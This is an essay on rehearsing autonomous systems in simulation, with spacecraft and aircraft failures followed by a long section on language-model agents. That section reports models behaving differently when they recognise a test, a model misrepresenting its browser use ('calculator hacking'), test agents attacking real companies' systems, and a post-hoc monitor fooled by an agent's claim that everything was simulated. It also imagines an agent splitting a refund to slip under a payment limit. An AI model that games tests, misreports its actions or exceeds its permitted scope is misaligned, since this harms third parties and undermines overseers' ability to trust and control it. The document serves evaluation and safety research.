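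This is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that the group would have found the fault before the flight. The researchers knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both halves of the group recognised the pattern from 1997. They also simplified the code by hand and did not prove that the simpler version kept every error in the original.

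Simulation could also have revealed the deadlock, but only if the engineers had controlled when the computer switched tasks. They could then have forced a switch at each point where two tasks interact, including the point between the check and the sleep. In the ground tests they left this timing to chance, and over 300 hours of system-level testing never produced the switch that triggers the deadlock.

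The team found the cause by Tuesday afternoon and wrote a repair. The project's managers refused to send it to the probe because it had not been tested enough. They knew that the fault was rare and had a contingency procedure for it, but they knew much less about what a hurried repair might do. They approved a new six-hour mission, which the team had designed and tested overnight, and flew it on the Friday with the fault still in the software. The deadlock didn't recur, and the agent met the remaining 30 per cent of its objectives.

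### Starliner's clock

Boeing launched its uncrewed Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station on 20 December 2019. The capsule timed its manoeuvres by a clock that it set from its Atlas V rocket. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time late in the countdown, but a coding error made the capsule read the rocket's clock before then, so the capsule's own clock was wrong by 11 hours.

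About half an hour after lift-off, the capsule should have fired its engines to reach a stable orbit. Its clock was hours fast, so it behaved as if the time for the burn had passed and skipped it. Controllers ordered the burn by radio after a delay caused partly by a poor link, but the capsule used so much fuel in the process that it could no longer reach the station. It landed in New Mexico two days later.

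Boeing had tested all of this software, but in pieces. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that Boeing and the rocket's operator, United Launch Alliance, ran a joint launch simulation that ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. According to NASASpaceflight (2020), another test started after separation and continued through the burn. That test presumably started with a correct clock, or it would have exposed the fault.

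Any test that begins partway through a mission needs a starting state, and testers naturally choose the state the vehicle ought to be in. If the previous stage actually leaves the vehicle in a different state, the tests of both stages can pass and the mission can still fail. An easier safeguard than running the whole mission in one test is to save the final state of each test, including the clock, and start the next test from it.

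John Mulholland, Boeing's manager for Starliner, said the joint test would have uncovered the problem if it had run "a number of minutes longer". If so, the clock was already wrong when the test stopped. The test would have caught the error without running longer if passing had required the capsule's clock to match the time since lift-off. Mulholland said this requirement was missing because the team hadn't recognised how sensitive the mission was to the clock.

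He denied that the team had cut corners. A single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, and the engineers thought it more logical to test many shorter segments. Splitting up a long test is common in the industry, and it lets a team repeat a one-hour segment with many different faults in the time that one complete run takes. The team's mistake was not doing a complete run as well.

### An emulator with the same gap

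The clock error prompted engineers to look for other faults while Starliner was still in orbit. They found one that could have destroyed the capsule. Before re-entry, the crew module separates from the service module, which carries the main thrusters. The service module then has to fire some of its thrusters to move out of the way, which requires a "jet map" that identifies each thruster and valve.

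Starliner needed two such maps, one for when the modules were joined and one for after they separated. The service module's propulsion controller came from an older design. SpaceNews reports that the documents defining the controller's connections to the rest of the spacecraft included only the first map. Without the second, the service module could have struck the crew module and damaged its heat shield.

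Boeing had tested this part of the software too. But the real controller was in New Mexico for a test firing of the thrusters, so engineers used an emulator, a program or device that imitates it. The emulator didn't have the correct map either, so the test didn't reveal the error. NASASpaceflight says this was because the emulator came from other Boeing programmes, and reports that the real controller already had the correct map, but Spaceflight Now describes the controller's own software as wrongly configured. The controller was back in the laboratory by the time of the flight. When engineers reran the sequence on it, they found the fault and sent a correction to the capsule about three hours before landing.

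A rehearsal caught this fault, but only after launch. The rehearsal needed only the right piece of hardware, not a new scenario or a large number of runs. If the clock had worked, the engineers might have had no reason to look before the two modules separated.

The joint review by NASA and Boeing found no single simple cause. NASA concluded that Boeing had many chances to find the two defects during its quality checks, and that intervention from the ground saved the vehicle in both cases (Via Satellite, 2020). By July 2020 the reviewers had made 80 recommendations. Of these, 21 concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight (NASASpaceflight, *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*, 2020). The reviewers had also asked for emulators similar enough to the flight system to reveal problems.

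Boeing followed this advice before the next flight, in 2022. SciTechDaily describes a five-day simulation of the whole mission, mostly in the company's software laboratory in Houston. Starliner then reached the station, although three of its service module's thrusters failed on the way. A software laboratory doesn't fire real thrusters, so a rehearsal there could have included such a failure only if someone had chosen to simulate it. Brinkmann also quotes a later judgement that NASA's and Boeing's inquiries into Starliner's early problems never found their root cause. If that is right, longer tests and better emulators addressed only part of the problem.

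### A cliff on the way to the landing site

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km and slowed down as planned. When it crossed the rim of Atlas crater, the ground below dropped by about three kilometres, and its laser rangefinder correctly measured a sudden increase in altitude.

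The software compared each measurement with its own estimate and rejected any that differed too much. ispace (2023) explains that engineers had added this filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor broke. Here the sensor was working and the estimate was wrong. The filter also made the error permanent, because once it classified the sensor as faulty, the software stopped using the sensor's measurements and had nothing to correct the estimate with.

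The altitude estimate reached zero when the lander was about five kilometres up. The company's summary doesn't explain how a three-kilometre cliff led to a five-kilometre error. The lander kept descending at less than one metre per second, as if it were about to touch down, until it ran out of fuel. A fall of five kilometres in the Moon's gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at nearly 130 metres per second.

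ispace had simulated many landings. Mehta (2023), in *Moon Monday #129*, reports from the company's press briefing that these simulations used real terrain data and that ispace had tested extensively for an earlier landing site, on the plains of Lacus Somniorum. It later moved the landing to Atlas. ispace says it made the change after the February 2021 critical design review, at which engineers settle the detailed design, but Mehta puts the decision only a month before the December 2022 launch.

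If Mehta's date is right, the company still had about five months before the landing. That may have been too little time to repeat the full programme of tests, but it was enough to simulate one descent along the new route. The simulation would have had to include the approach, because the cliff was on the way to the landing site and a run covering only the last few hundred metres would have missed it. With an accurate map of the terrain, a single run would very probably have exposed the fault, which didn't depend on unlucky timing or broken equipment.

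To expose the filter's weakness, engineers had to test it with a working rangefinder over ground that changes height abruptly. Tests with a deliberately broken rangefinder would have made the filter look like a good safeguard, because it would have rejected the false measurements as its designers intended. A team testing any rule that switches off a suspect sensor has to include strange but true measurements as well as false ones.

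When ispace moved the landing site, the mission changed and the earlier simulations no longer described it. The code may not have changed, so freezing the software would have given no protection. Something similar happened on a small scale with Remote Agent. Its planner searched for its first plan differently than the team had seen on the ground, because the file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft differed from the one on the papabed. Nayak and colleagues count the good plan that resulted as evidence that the planner was robust. It is, but the team had also unknowingly rehearsed a slightly different mission from the one it flew. Comparing the files' checksums would have revealed the difference.

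### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. The jet is one of the prototypes the US Air Force is considering as uncrewed companions for its fighters. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May.

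No one has attributed the crash to the learned or tactical part of the software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguishes the autopilot, which handles basic flying, from the mission autonomy software, which two other companies are developing and which directs the autopilot. A rehearsal that covered only the mission software would have left out the autopilot, the part that failed.

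General Atomics' president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the fault was in a newly designed autopilot for hard manoeuvres. The autopilot uses non-linear inversion, which starts from the required motion and calculates backwards, through a mathematical model of the aircraft, to the control movements that will produce it. The model includes the aircraft's weight and balance. If the real centre of gravity is further back than in the model, for example, the same control movement raises the nose more than the autopilot calculated. General Atomics hasn't said in which direction the weight and balance figures were wrong or how the error arose.

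There is no public record of what the company simulated before the flight. It may have simulated take-offs at many weights or only at the planned one. People outside the programme therefore can't attribute the crash to a missing scenario, an inaccurate simulator or anything else about the rehearsal, or name the test that would have prevented it.

Alexander contrasted the new autopilot's 43 or so flights with the almost 700,000 flown on the company's standard one. Those 700,000 flights are weak evidence about the new software, because they used a different program for aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard. Even 43 flights without a failure would only support an upper bound of about 7 per cent on the failure rate.

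Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One that the response to the mishap supports a policy of accepting risk in testing to avoid it in operations (*General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, 2026). This makes sense for an aircraft that has no crew and flies from a desert airfield. But the policy is easier to defend for faults that only a flight can reveal, and the published facts don't show whether the fault behind this mishap was one of them.

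### Mistakes that the simulator shares

The benefit of running more simulations depends on how a fault got through. Suppose a deadlock like Remote Agent's occurs in one simulated mission in 5,000. The chance of seeing it is 63 per cent after 5,000 runs and 95 per cent after 15,000, so enough runs would probably reveal it. If the later of Boeing's two separate tests always started with the right time, repeating them would never have revealed the wrong clock, but one continuous run would have. For ispace, one simulated landing at Atlas would have been more useful than another thousand on the plains of the original site.

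Repeating a simulation won't reveal a mistake that the agent and the simulator share. In the harbour survey, suppose the chart gives a depth of 12 metres where a new sandbank has reduced it to 8. The planner uses the chart to set the vehicle's route, and the engineers use it to build the simulated seabed. The simulated vehicle passes safely over the spot in every run, but the real one will hit the sandbank on its first trip. Changing the random seed won't reveal the error, and neither will better hardware if its signals come from the same incorrect seabed.

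Varying the scenarios helps only within the limits testers set. Remote Agent's testers varied the length of the probe's turns but assumed that no turn took more than 20 minutes, when real turns could take over an hour. Their scenarios covered every pair of the chosen settings and found most of the 211 planner problems reported in 1998, but other problems turned up outside the formal tests in 1999. One depended on a combination of three quantities: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures and the length of a turn. In response, the team studied the planner's rules and identified 25 moments at which its plans would change shape. It ran 88 tests around those moments and found two more bugs.

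Separate teams can still make the same error if they work from the same document. Even if one group had written Starliner's flight software and another its emulator, both could have read the same interface documents and left out the same jet map. The satellite team that generated its safety checks from the planner's rules ran a similar risk. A comparison with the real controller, which didn't come from the emulator, exposed the missing map.

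A team can look for shared mistakes by listing every figure that the agent and the simulator take from a common source, then checking the important ones independently. For example, it could measure the harbour's depth from a boat, or check an aircraft's weight and balance by putting it on scales. This method will miss an assumption so natural that nobody thinks to list it, such as that the ground under a lander changes height gradually. Hazard analysis has a better chance of finding such an assumption, because it would lead engineers to ask what could make a working altimeter appear faulty.

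### The faults nobody reports

These cases don't show that rehearsal usually fails, because a crash attracts an investigation and press coverage, while a fault that engineers find and fix before launch is seldom reported. Even within a project, records can be incomplete. Nayak and colleagues write that Remote Agent's developers fixed a significant number of bugs during integration, often without entering them in the formal reporting system. Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose faults. According to Universe Today's *NASA has a Pretty Big Checklist for Boeing to Fix on Starliner*, the full list of corrective actions after the 2019 flight is proprietary.

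Calculating the share of faults that rehearsal catches requires the number caught and the number missed. Remote Agent is unusual in having both, but published counts of the faults caught differ. Nayak and colleagues report over 800 bugs found in six months of testing, mostly on the simplest equipment. Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 over 18 months. If the deadlock was the only fault that testing missed, testing caught 99 per cent of faults by the lowest count and 99.9 per cent by the highest.

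Neither percentage is very reliable. The bugs that testers found include trivial ones and ones that any first run would have revealed, and the flights lasted little more than a day in total, so they can't have exposed every remaining bug. The percentages also don't measure how severe the missed faults were. Missing one fault in 800 is an excellent record unless that fault is serious enough to leave a lander five kilometres above the Moon.

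Hindsight makes the missing test look obvious. After the Starliner flight, it was clear that the joint simulation should have run a few minutes longer. But the engineers planning the tests could have extended or changed them in thousands of ways, most of which would have found nothing.

A team can roughly estimate what share of faults its rehearsal catches by planting some. One engineer puts 20 errors into a copy of the agent's programming, such as a missing critical section or a clock that starts too early. Colleagues who haven't been told what the errors are then run the usual rehearsal. If they find 15, the rehearsal catches about 75 per cent of faults like those. The estimate is probably too high for real faults, because an engineer can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has already thought of.

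## Does a language-model agent behave the same in a simulated deployment?

Unlike Starliner's software, an agent built on a language model can sometimes tell a test from real work, and it may act differently when it does.

Language-model agents act through software tools, so their simulated world consists of users, files, services and permissions. Suppose a ferry company wants an agent to answer customers' emails and pay refunds. In rehearsal, the agent reads invented emails, looks up bookings in a copy of the database, and sends refunds to a stand-in payment service that records them without moving any money. At launch, the company gives it access to the real inbox and the real payment service. From then on the agent acts directly, unlike the model that planned the Mars drives, whose commands engineers checked before sending.

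A database is easy to reproduce because a copy returns the same results as the original. Customers and other companies' services are much harder to imitate. Permissions are also easy to get wrong. If the simulated refund service accepts every refund but the real one refuses any above £500, testers won't see what the agent does after a refusal. It might, for example, split a £700 refund into two to stay under the limit.

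### Simulations written by hand

The company could write the emails and the stand-in services by hand, as Kekatos and colleagues did for their simulated medical evacuations. The services then follow fixed rules, so a program can check the results exactly. The company can also include rare threats, such as a customer who hides a malicious instruction in an email. But the failure rate on hand-picked scenarios doesn't show how often the agent will fail in ordinary use.

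The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a fixed safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A team relying on this test would have judged the models worse at respecting warnings than they were in real use. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so part of the gap may be because the test cases were harder.

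### A model that plays the tools

A programming agent can type any command, and nobody can write a reply to every command in advance. A second language model can generate the replies instead, which saves a great deal of work, but its replies may contradict each other. For example, if the agent deletes a booking that later reappears in a list, the rehearsal has tested the agent in an inconsistent environment.

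Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to make such replies realistic. They used about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, and supplied the model that played the tools with four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical command could get an identical reply
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the model could run commands
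- a database of earlier commands and their real results
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

To test the realism, another model read the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it picked the simulated ending in 11.6 per cent of cases. With all four, it did so in 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

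This result is strong, but the judge was based on GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools. A newer agent might detect inconsistencies that the judge missed. The researchers also found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often when it repeated its own tasks in the simulation as it had in reality. Predicting a new model's behaviour is harder because the model may take different actions, and the original record then contains few of the tool replies it needs.

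### Replaying real conversations

The most direct evidence on prediction comes from the same study's work on ChatGPT, which replayed ordinary conversations with a new model in place of the old one:

1. The researchers took a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Other models searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds. The share of replies with each kind became the forecast.
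4. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same counting method to its real conversations.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts included a change they had made to the method after the model's release.

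For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, cover only some of these kinds. On those, the replays were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the existing tests.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the replays with a much simpler forecast, which was harder to beat. It assumed that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of behavior, but not on average. They were more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rate had changed less. So a replay is most useful when the new model behaves very differently from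 the old one, though a team can't know beforehand whether it will.

Across three releases, the forecast and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were good, because even a forecast of no change will correlate well with the real rates if some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations were then the same as in reality, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most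 of the large errors, and without the errors it caused, the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they had generated the replies with different software from the live service, and have since corrected this.

Calculator hacking was also the method's main success. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later showed that a replay would have exposed it before release. But this is only one example, and the behaviour was relatively common. A million replays would probably miss a disastrous failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay also can't test how a model uses a new tool that doesn't appear in any old conversation.

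Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private records, so the researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside evaluator could therefore make a rough forecast without the developer's records.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This problem seldom arises in physical simulators. A learned pilot that exploits a simulator's missing gravity doesn't need to tell simulation from reality, because it would make the same steep climb in both. But a language model has been trained on a lot of text about how people test language models, and an email from an implausible customer may be enough for it to recognize a test.

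Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways. They can ask the model whether a conversation is a test, read its written reasoning for signs that it has raised the question itself, or examine its internal activity. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls the first two "prompted" and "unprompted" evaluation awareness.

Williams and colleagues used both on GPT-5.2. They also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how overseers will judge the work. Some of their tests came from a September 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI on training models not to scheme, and others gave the model opportunities to cheat:

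| Measure | Tests of misbehaviour | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The agent's reasoning mentions a test of its conduct | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The agent's reasoning includes metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The replayed conversations were much closer to real ones, with rates within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

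The first row shows that the model can identify a test when asked, but not that the agent considered the question while it worked. The second row can miss cases where an agent recognises a test without mentioning it.

Internal measurements can help detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer. A score of 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect, so the probes did better than chance, but the signal was not always strong. A probe might detect only the way test prompts are written, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that the signals remained after researchers rewrote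 the prompts.

Models appear to be getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use better than chance, but not as well as people. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

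For Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, a judge used evidence from the model's internal activity to score each test record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's recognition of the test had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's records reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

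### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises both results.

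Other evidence suggests that the newest models do behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes giving models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it, compared with 57 and 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, as thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

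This experiment is more informative than a count of suspicious remarks, because only one sentence differed between the two sets of runs. But it covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from letting it infer this.

A model that recognises a simulation doesn't always behave better. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may also behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones, yet they respected warnings less often in the test cases.

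The reason may be what the models thought the test was about. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because a warning can look like a planted instruction. However, the wrong guesses may not have caused the failures, since a confusing scenario could lead to both.

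A rehearsal team therefore needs to know the direction and size of the effect. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting neither. If recognition shaped a choice in 43 per cent of the records, the model's real behaviour could be worse or better than the tests suggest.

### Making the test less obvious

One response is to make rehearsals more realistic, and the low recognition rates in the replayed conversations are the best evidence that this can work. The UK AISI case study distinguishes between two reasons an agent may suspect a test, which are that its surroundings look artificial or that the task is unusual. If the unusual task will also occur in real use, the agent will probably be suspicious there too, so the test still represents real use reasonably well. Artificial surroundings are the larger problem because they disappear at launch.

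But Infobae reports that OpenAI warned in December 2026 that newer models recognise simulated environments that seemed realistic to earlier ones. OpenAI also warned that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal the simulation, even when it replays a real conversation.

A second response is to measure whether the agent recognises the test and how that affects the behaviour being tested. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also adjust it. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity during a test until it behaved as it did with real users. They knew what that behaviour should look like because they had trained the model to produce it, but a team rehearsing a new agent doesn't know how it will behave with real users. If recognition is too strong, an evaluator can also decline to give a verdict, as at least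 one outside evaluator has done.

The third is to keep monitoring the agent after launch. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring in real use and auditing agents that look for failures, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). In its March review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the independent evaluation organisation METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident.

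A record can show no incidents because nobody noticed them. An early version of Opus 4.6 gained access to an outsider's computer system during a test in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until at least August.

### When the simulation was real

That test was one of several that people had mistakenly connected to the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed the first three cases. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment.

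In each exercise, a model had to find hidden information on a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The targets were simulated, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the tests, and says neither company knew about the connection.

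In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In a second exercise, harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had made for the exercise ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model gained access to an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed anything.

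In effect, these agents had launched without anyone deciding they should. They also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full abilities.

In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew this claim as too strong, because it was based on what the models had said they believed. By then, its researchers had rerun parts of the records with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that Mythos 5 was on the real internet didn't change its actions much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

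Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. The same method showed what would have stopped it:

| Change to the record | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | about 67% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | about 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

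A clear prohibition affected this model's behavior far more than evidence that its environment was real. Anthropic suspects that training may be part of the problem. Many of its training environments are simulated, so a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is uncertain. This complicates the case for realistic rehearsals, because if simulations contain convincing companies and websites, a convincing website is no longer good evidence that the agent is dealing with a real one.

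### The checks that followed

Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out checks for its own cyber tests and for outside partners who test unreleased models:

- **Isolation:** testers verify before every evaluation that the environment has no unintended connection.
- **Solvable tasks:** testers confirm that the agent can complete the exercise, because an agent facing an impossible task often looks for a way round it.
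- **Scope:** the prompt states which systems and actions the exercise includes. It says "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".
- **Monitoring:** a program watches the run and stops it if the agent goes outside the permitted scope, then alerts a person.

The change of wording is small but important. A misconfigured network makes the old sentence false, while the new one still applies.

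Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models until these rules were in place. It also searched about 481 million records from tests, training and other internal use and found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

Anthropic's tests before release had missed the problem because none combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has now added such a scenario, in which another model simulates the environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The simulating model actively tries to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates aren't forecasts of behaviour in real use.

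Evaluation awareness affects this scenario too. In every run where the agent took a severely harmful action, it had treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to take severe actions. Both changes would probably have helped in the original incidents, but Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results carry over to the real world.

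Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The new monitors that can stop a run caught them reliably. Another new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

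## Who decides that a simulator is good enough?

Accreditation is an authority's formal decision that people may rely on a simulator for a stated purpose. It normally follows verification and validation of the simulator. For the harbour simulator, verification checks that a tide entered as 0.4 metres per second moves the vehicle 0.4 metres each second, and validation checks whether the real tide runs at that speed. Accreditation is meant to expose assumptions like the one that let Anthropic's models reach real companies' systems, when two firms misunderstood how the test machines were connected.

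The decision has to specify a purpose, because the fidelity a simulator needs depends on its use. An authority could accredit a simulator with accurate tides and crude sonar for checking the net condition, but not for checking the coverage condition.

### Five steps for one harbour

Suppose the survey company wants to rely on its simulator for the vehicle with the shortened four-minute limit on lost beacon fixes.

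1. **State the decision.** May the vehicle survey this channel on an ebb tide, given the risk that it drifts into the nets?
2. **List the quantities it depends on.** The main one is the current at the bend. After losing its beacons, the vehicle drifts for up to 315 seconds before it gets a GPS fix, and the net zone is 150 metres away. The simulated current of 0.4 metres per second carries it 126 metres. A current of 0.476 would carry it all the way, so the real current can exceed the simulated one by at most 19 per cent.
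3. **Compare simulated and real data.** Engineers put a current meter at the bend for several ebb tides that they didn't use to build the simulator. At worst, the real current is 0.05 metres per second stronger than the simulated one, which leaves about eight metres to spare.
4. **Record the limits.** The comparison covered ebb tides in calm weather. It didn't cover storms or sonar images, so the accreditation excludes both.
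5. **Accept the risk.** Somebody with the authority to risk the vehicle decides whether eight metres is enough.

The second step determines the required accuracy, before anyone measures the simulator's error. A team that measures first will be tempted to call whatever error it finds acceptable. The last step requires judging what the vehicle and the nets are worth, so the engineers who built the simulator shouldn't do it alone.

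### Threats that no test range can supply

The Pentagon's Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), at Patuxent River in Maryland, is a well-documented case of accreditation. Pilots sit in replica F-35 cockpits, and the simulator runs the fighter's own mission software against simulated enemies. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports on its progress each year in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, retitled *F-35 Lightning II* for the 2025 fiscal year. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also covers it in an annual series, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*.

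The F-35 has a human pilot, but its testers faced a problem that any combat agent will share. On open-air ranges, ground equipment imitates the signals of enemy radars, and the testers had 16 of these emulators. DOT&E wrote in 2020 that the ranges couldn't reproduce modern threats in realistic types and numbers, and that the only adequate test besides simulation would be real combat against a comparable power. According to FlightGlobal, open-air testing could also let foreign adversaries record the emissions of the F-35's classified sensors and work out what the aircraft can do.

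Testers need the simulator because they can't stage dense air defences for real, but this also makes it hard to validate, since they have no real outcome to compare with the simulated one. According to DOT&E's 2022 report, the JSE team assembled evidence for each component and then examined the whole system to check that the models interacted correctly. That approach is sensible, but it could miss an effect that appears only when many real radars and missiles operate together, if nobody had modelled it.

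### Accredited with 65 known deficiencies

The Pentagon needed the JSE to finish the F-35's initial operational tests, which inform the decision to start full-rate production. GAO reports that officials first scheduled that decision for March 2012. By 2020, the simulator was more than three years late. In August 2020, the programme office concluded that the JSE did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities and ruled out further testing in it until engineers had fixed it, according to GAO's 2021 review. Carnegie Mellon University, Johns Hopkins University and the Georgia Tech Research Institute found in a preliminary analysis that the JSE was feasible, Defense Daily reported in *Lack of F-35 Full-Rate Production Decision Provides "Launching Point for Criticism of Program"*. That finding means only that engineers could build the simulator, which is much weaker than finding it accurate.

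Part of the delay came from fixing faults that validation had found. In April 2022, GAO counted 32 deficiencies that engineers had to fix before testing. By late October, DOT&E reported that only two were left, but it expected further checks to reveal more. In February 2023, GAO counted six. GAO gives the example of a cockpit display that lost track of certain surface-to-air missile threats under some conditions. If a pilot had been shot down in the simulator for that reason, the F-35 would have looked worse than it is.

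On 1 September 2023, the F-35 Executive Committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" for these tests only, on the recommendation of the operational test agency. The programme office certified that the simulator was ready. DOT&E then made its own assessment and approved the test plan. DOT&E's check matters because the programme has waited more than a decade for a production decision and has a strong interest in a favourable answer.

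The simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, in the models of the aircraft, the battlespace, and friendly and enemy forces. A simulator with known faults can still be accredited if someone has worked out how each fault affects the planned tests. DOT&E says it assessed the measures taken to compensate for these deficiencies and judged the testing adequate. Its public report doesn't list the deficiencies, so outsiders can't check that judgement from it.

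### Sixty-four trials, after most of the delay

Pilots flew the remaining 64 trials that same month, which made up 42 per cent of the mission trials the F-35 needed. Eleven tested defence against enemy aircraft, 22 tested defence against cruise missiles, and 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. DOT&E sent its classified results to decision-makers in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March, 12 years later than originally planned.

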